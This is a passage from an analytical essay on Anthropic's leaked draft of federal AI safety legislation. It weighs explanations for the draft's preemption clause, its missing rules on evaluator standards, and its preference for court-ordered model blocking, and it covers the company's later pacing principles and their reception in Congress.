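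The conflict is clearest in Massachusetts. A bill in the state senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic split from other large technology companies over the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, and Amodei names Massachusetts among the states where the company promoted bills stronger than SB 53. The federal draft would have overridden the Massachusetts bill's main requirement. Poor coordination between Anthropic's state and federal teams is a plausible explanation, since a company with a single plan would be unlikely to lobby for a state law while asking Congress to override it.

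Haste is a much weaker explanation for the missing provisions on evaluators. Anthropic's framework recommended government standards for evaluators and suggested exploring licences, but Hashim found neither in the draft. The draft kept other parts of the framework. According to Bot Mutiny, it would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. A hurried team might omit one clause by accident, but it is less likely to omit both the standards and the licences, the two parts that would have given the government control over evaluators.

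Amodei does not list the evaluator rules or the blocking procedure among the mistakes, and he defends the use of courts. His account therefore covers only one of the critics' main complaints.

### Commercial interest

Hashim thinks the draft reads as though Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the blocking procedure.

The timing gives this some support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in mid-September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. The company was still circulating the draft that month. In June the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and investors would welcome a law that made a sudden shutdown less likely. This shows that Anthropic had a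 commercial motive, but not that the motive shaped the text.

Anthropic's record on earlier bills is mixed. *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Campus Technology, 2024) reports that Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Amodei now says that all the large AI companies detested the bill, and that he spent weeks working on alternative versions and tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition. Anthropic gave its support only after winning changes. In July 2024 it had asked legislators to remove most enforcement that could take place before a catastrophe, and to drop a planned state agency for frontier models.

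In 2025 Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. It was less supportive of RAISE, and complained while the bill was pending that some key definitions were too broad or unclear. Quartz reported that Amodei later cited both laws as early templates for regulation.

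The strongest evidence against a purely commercial explanation is Anthropic's opposition to Illinois bill SB 3444, reported by Fortune (2026). The bill, which OpenAI backed in April 2026, would free frontier developers from liability even for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did over $1 billion in property damage. A company concerned only with protecting itself would have welcomed the bill.

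These positions suggest that Anthropic will accept disclosure, audits and liability, all of which cost it money, but is wary of letting officials stop a product on their own judgement. It took that view on SB 1047 in 2024 and again in the federal draft. The preference suits its business, and the company may also believe that courts make better decisions than officials.

### Fear of the executive branch

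In another explanation, which Hashim quotes with approval, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

The company had reason to be afraid. Its lobbying in May 2025 irritated White House officials, according to Albergotti. After Newsom signed SB 53 that autumn, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors. Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. The order against Fable 5 followed in June 2026. Amodei writes that parts of the government were hostile to Anthropic partly because it had pushed for state laws.

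But Anthropic wanted to limit officials' discretion before any of this. When it asked for changes to SB 1047, Joe Biden was president and the bill would have given power to California. In October 2026 it also told Newsom that courts should be able to block risky models, although he was not hostile to the company and had signed the law it supported. Fear of one administration does not explain why the company gave similar advice to another government.

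The draft would also have done little to protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June, if Cimino is right that it left export controls unchanged. Anthropic's bad experience probably strengthened its existing preference for courts.

### A text for a divided Congress

Cimino says the draft includes the preemption clause because some members of Congress will not support an AI bill that leaves the states free to regulate. Amodei's account of SB 1047 helps explain why the company thinks this way. He says the governor was almost certain to veto that bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He says SB 53 passed because its author compromised enough for a large company other than Anthropic to stay neutral. He adds that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger version, which the author used as one source for the bill.

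Amodei also argues that safety advocates damaged their own cause in 2024 by promoting a bill that was too strong and turning it into a fight between camps on social media. He thinks this helped build the coalition against regulation that shaped the next two years.

His argument deserves some weight, because SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after its author had moderated it by accepting many of Anthropic's changes. Another year of progress in AI may also have made legislators more willing to act, and it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of a milder text.

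The FRONTIER Act is a bigger problem for the bargaining explanation. Obernolte, a Republican, had already backed licensed IVOs and emergency orders in exchange for preemption on the same three subjects. In its draft, Anthropic offered opponents of regulation similar preemption and asked for less in return. This would make sense if the company believed the House bill could not pass, which is a reasonable view given the bill's slow progress. But Amodei does not argue this in his post, and he denies that the draft was the opening of a negotiation over AI safety legislation for 2027.

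No single explanation accounts for the whole draft. Most likely, Anthropic already preferred courts to the discretion of officials, its dispute with the administration strengthened that preference, and a federal team working quickly wrote a preemption clause that contradicted the company's own work in the states. The lack of standards for evaluators is still the hardest part to explain innocently.

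### What happened to the promised revision?

Cimino said in October that Anthropic would update the preemption language. Seven weeks later, Amodei's post neither included nor mentioned a revised text. He thought an informal framework might work better than more legislative language, because members of Congress could take ideas from it for their own bills. Anthropic has therefore published no wording for the changes Cimino described, so they can't yet be compared with the October draft.

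Anthropic has instead published a broader set of principles. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Advanced models would have to undergo testing and auditing.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.
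- The law would also govern the pace of frontier development more generally.

The speed limit Anthropic wants in law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

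The leak probably did not cause most of this. Amodei had called for slower progress a month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and he says the policy team was working on those ideas while it turned the older framework into legislative text. The backlash is more likely to have changed his position on state laws, since he now wants federal rules to be mainly a floor.

He writes that Anthropic will support state and federal bills, or propose amendments, depending on how well they fit these principles. He does not name the FRONTIER Act, but it would meet some of them. IVOs would have broad access to a developer, although they would not have to work inside the company. But the act has no waiting period for automated research, and it would prevent states from setting stricter rules. If Anthropic applies its principles consistently, it should ask for the House bill to be stronger on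 both points.

### Lawmakers and other AI companies

If Amodei's account is right, some congressional offices apparently wanted legislative text. According to Bot Mutiny, Politico did not say which lawmakers Anthropic had approached or whether anyone planned to introduce the draft. Hashim links to critics including Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. The draft would have overridden much of that law.

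In the Senate, Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Politico reported on the day of the leak that the effort faced resistance from some safety groups and from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, who want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Their objections were about the Senate effort, but they would apply at least as strongly to Anthropic's draft, which gives Commerce so little control over the reviews.

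OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December OpenAI also wanted to pace development. This does not amount to support for the draft, because a company can favour a slowdown that also applies to its rivals and still oppose a particular rule about who inspects its models.

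### Could the draft lower what Congress asks for?

Critics worry about the draft partly because of who wrote it. Suppose one senator wants licensed evaluators and another wants no compulsory evaluation. Requiring evaluators to register, but not to hold a licence, might look like a fair compromise. But if Anthropic, the AI company best known for its concern about safety, asks only for registration, the second senator can treat registration as the most demanding position and offer voluntary evaluation as the compromise. Opponents of a stronger bill could also say that even Anthropic did not think it necessary.

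Hashim also thinks Congress is unusually open to AI legislation, and worries that passing a weak bill now could prevent a stronger one later.

The draft could plausibly do harm this way, but Hashim and Mowshowitz were predicting the effect, since both wrote within four days of the leak. Good evidence of it would be a specific change, such as an amendment to H.R. 9925 that replaced IVO licences with registration, or a Senate bill that required Commerce to petition a court before blocking a model. Even then, it would be hard to show that the idea came from Anthropic, because other companies and some members of Congress also want lighter rules. The congressional offices that received the draft before 16 October could have borrowed from it without saying so.

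Publication has probably made the preemption clause less influential, because a member of Congress who cited it as Anthropic's position would now have to explain why Amodei calls it too broad. The election also matters because Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh notes, and Politico reported that Democrats had rejected some earlier preemption proposals for fear of weakening the laws in California, Illinois and New York.

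The draft could have more lasting influence on blocking, because Amodei still supports using courts. A member who dislikes the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can quote him to argue for replacing them with a court petition.
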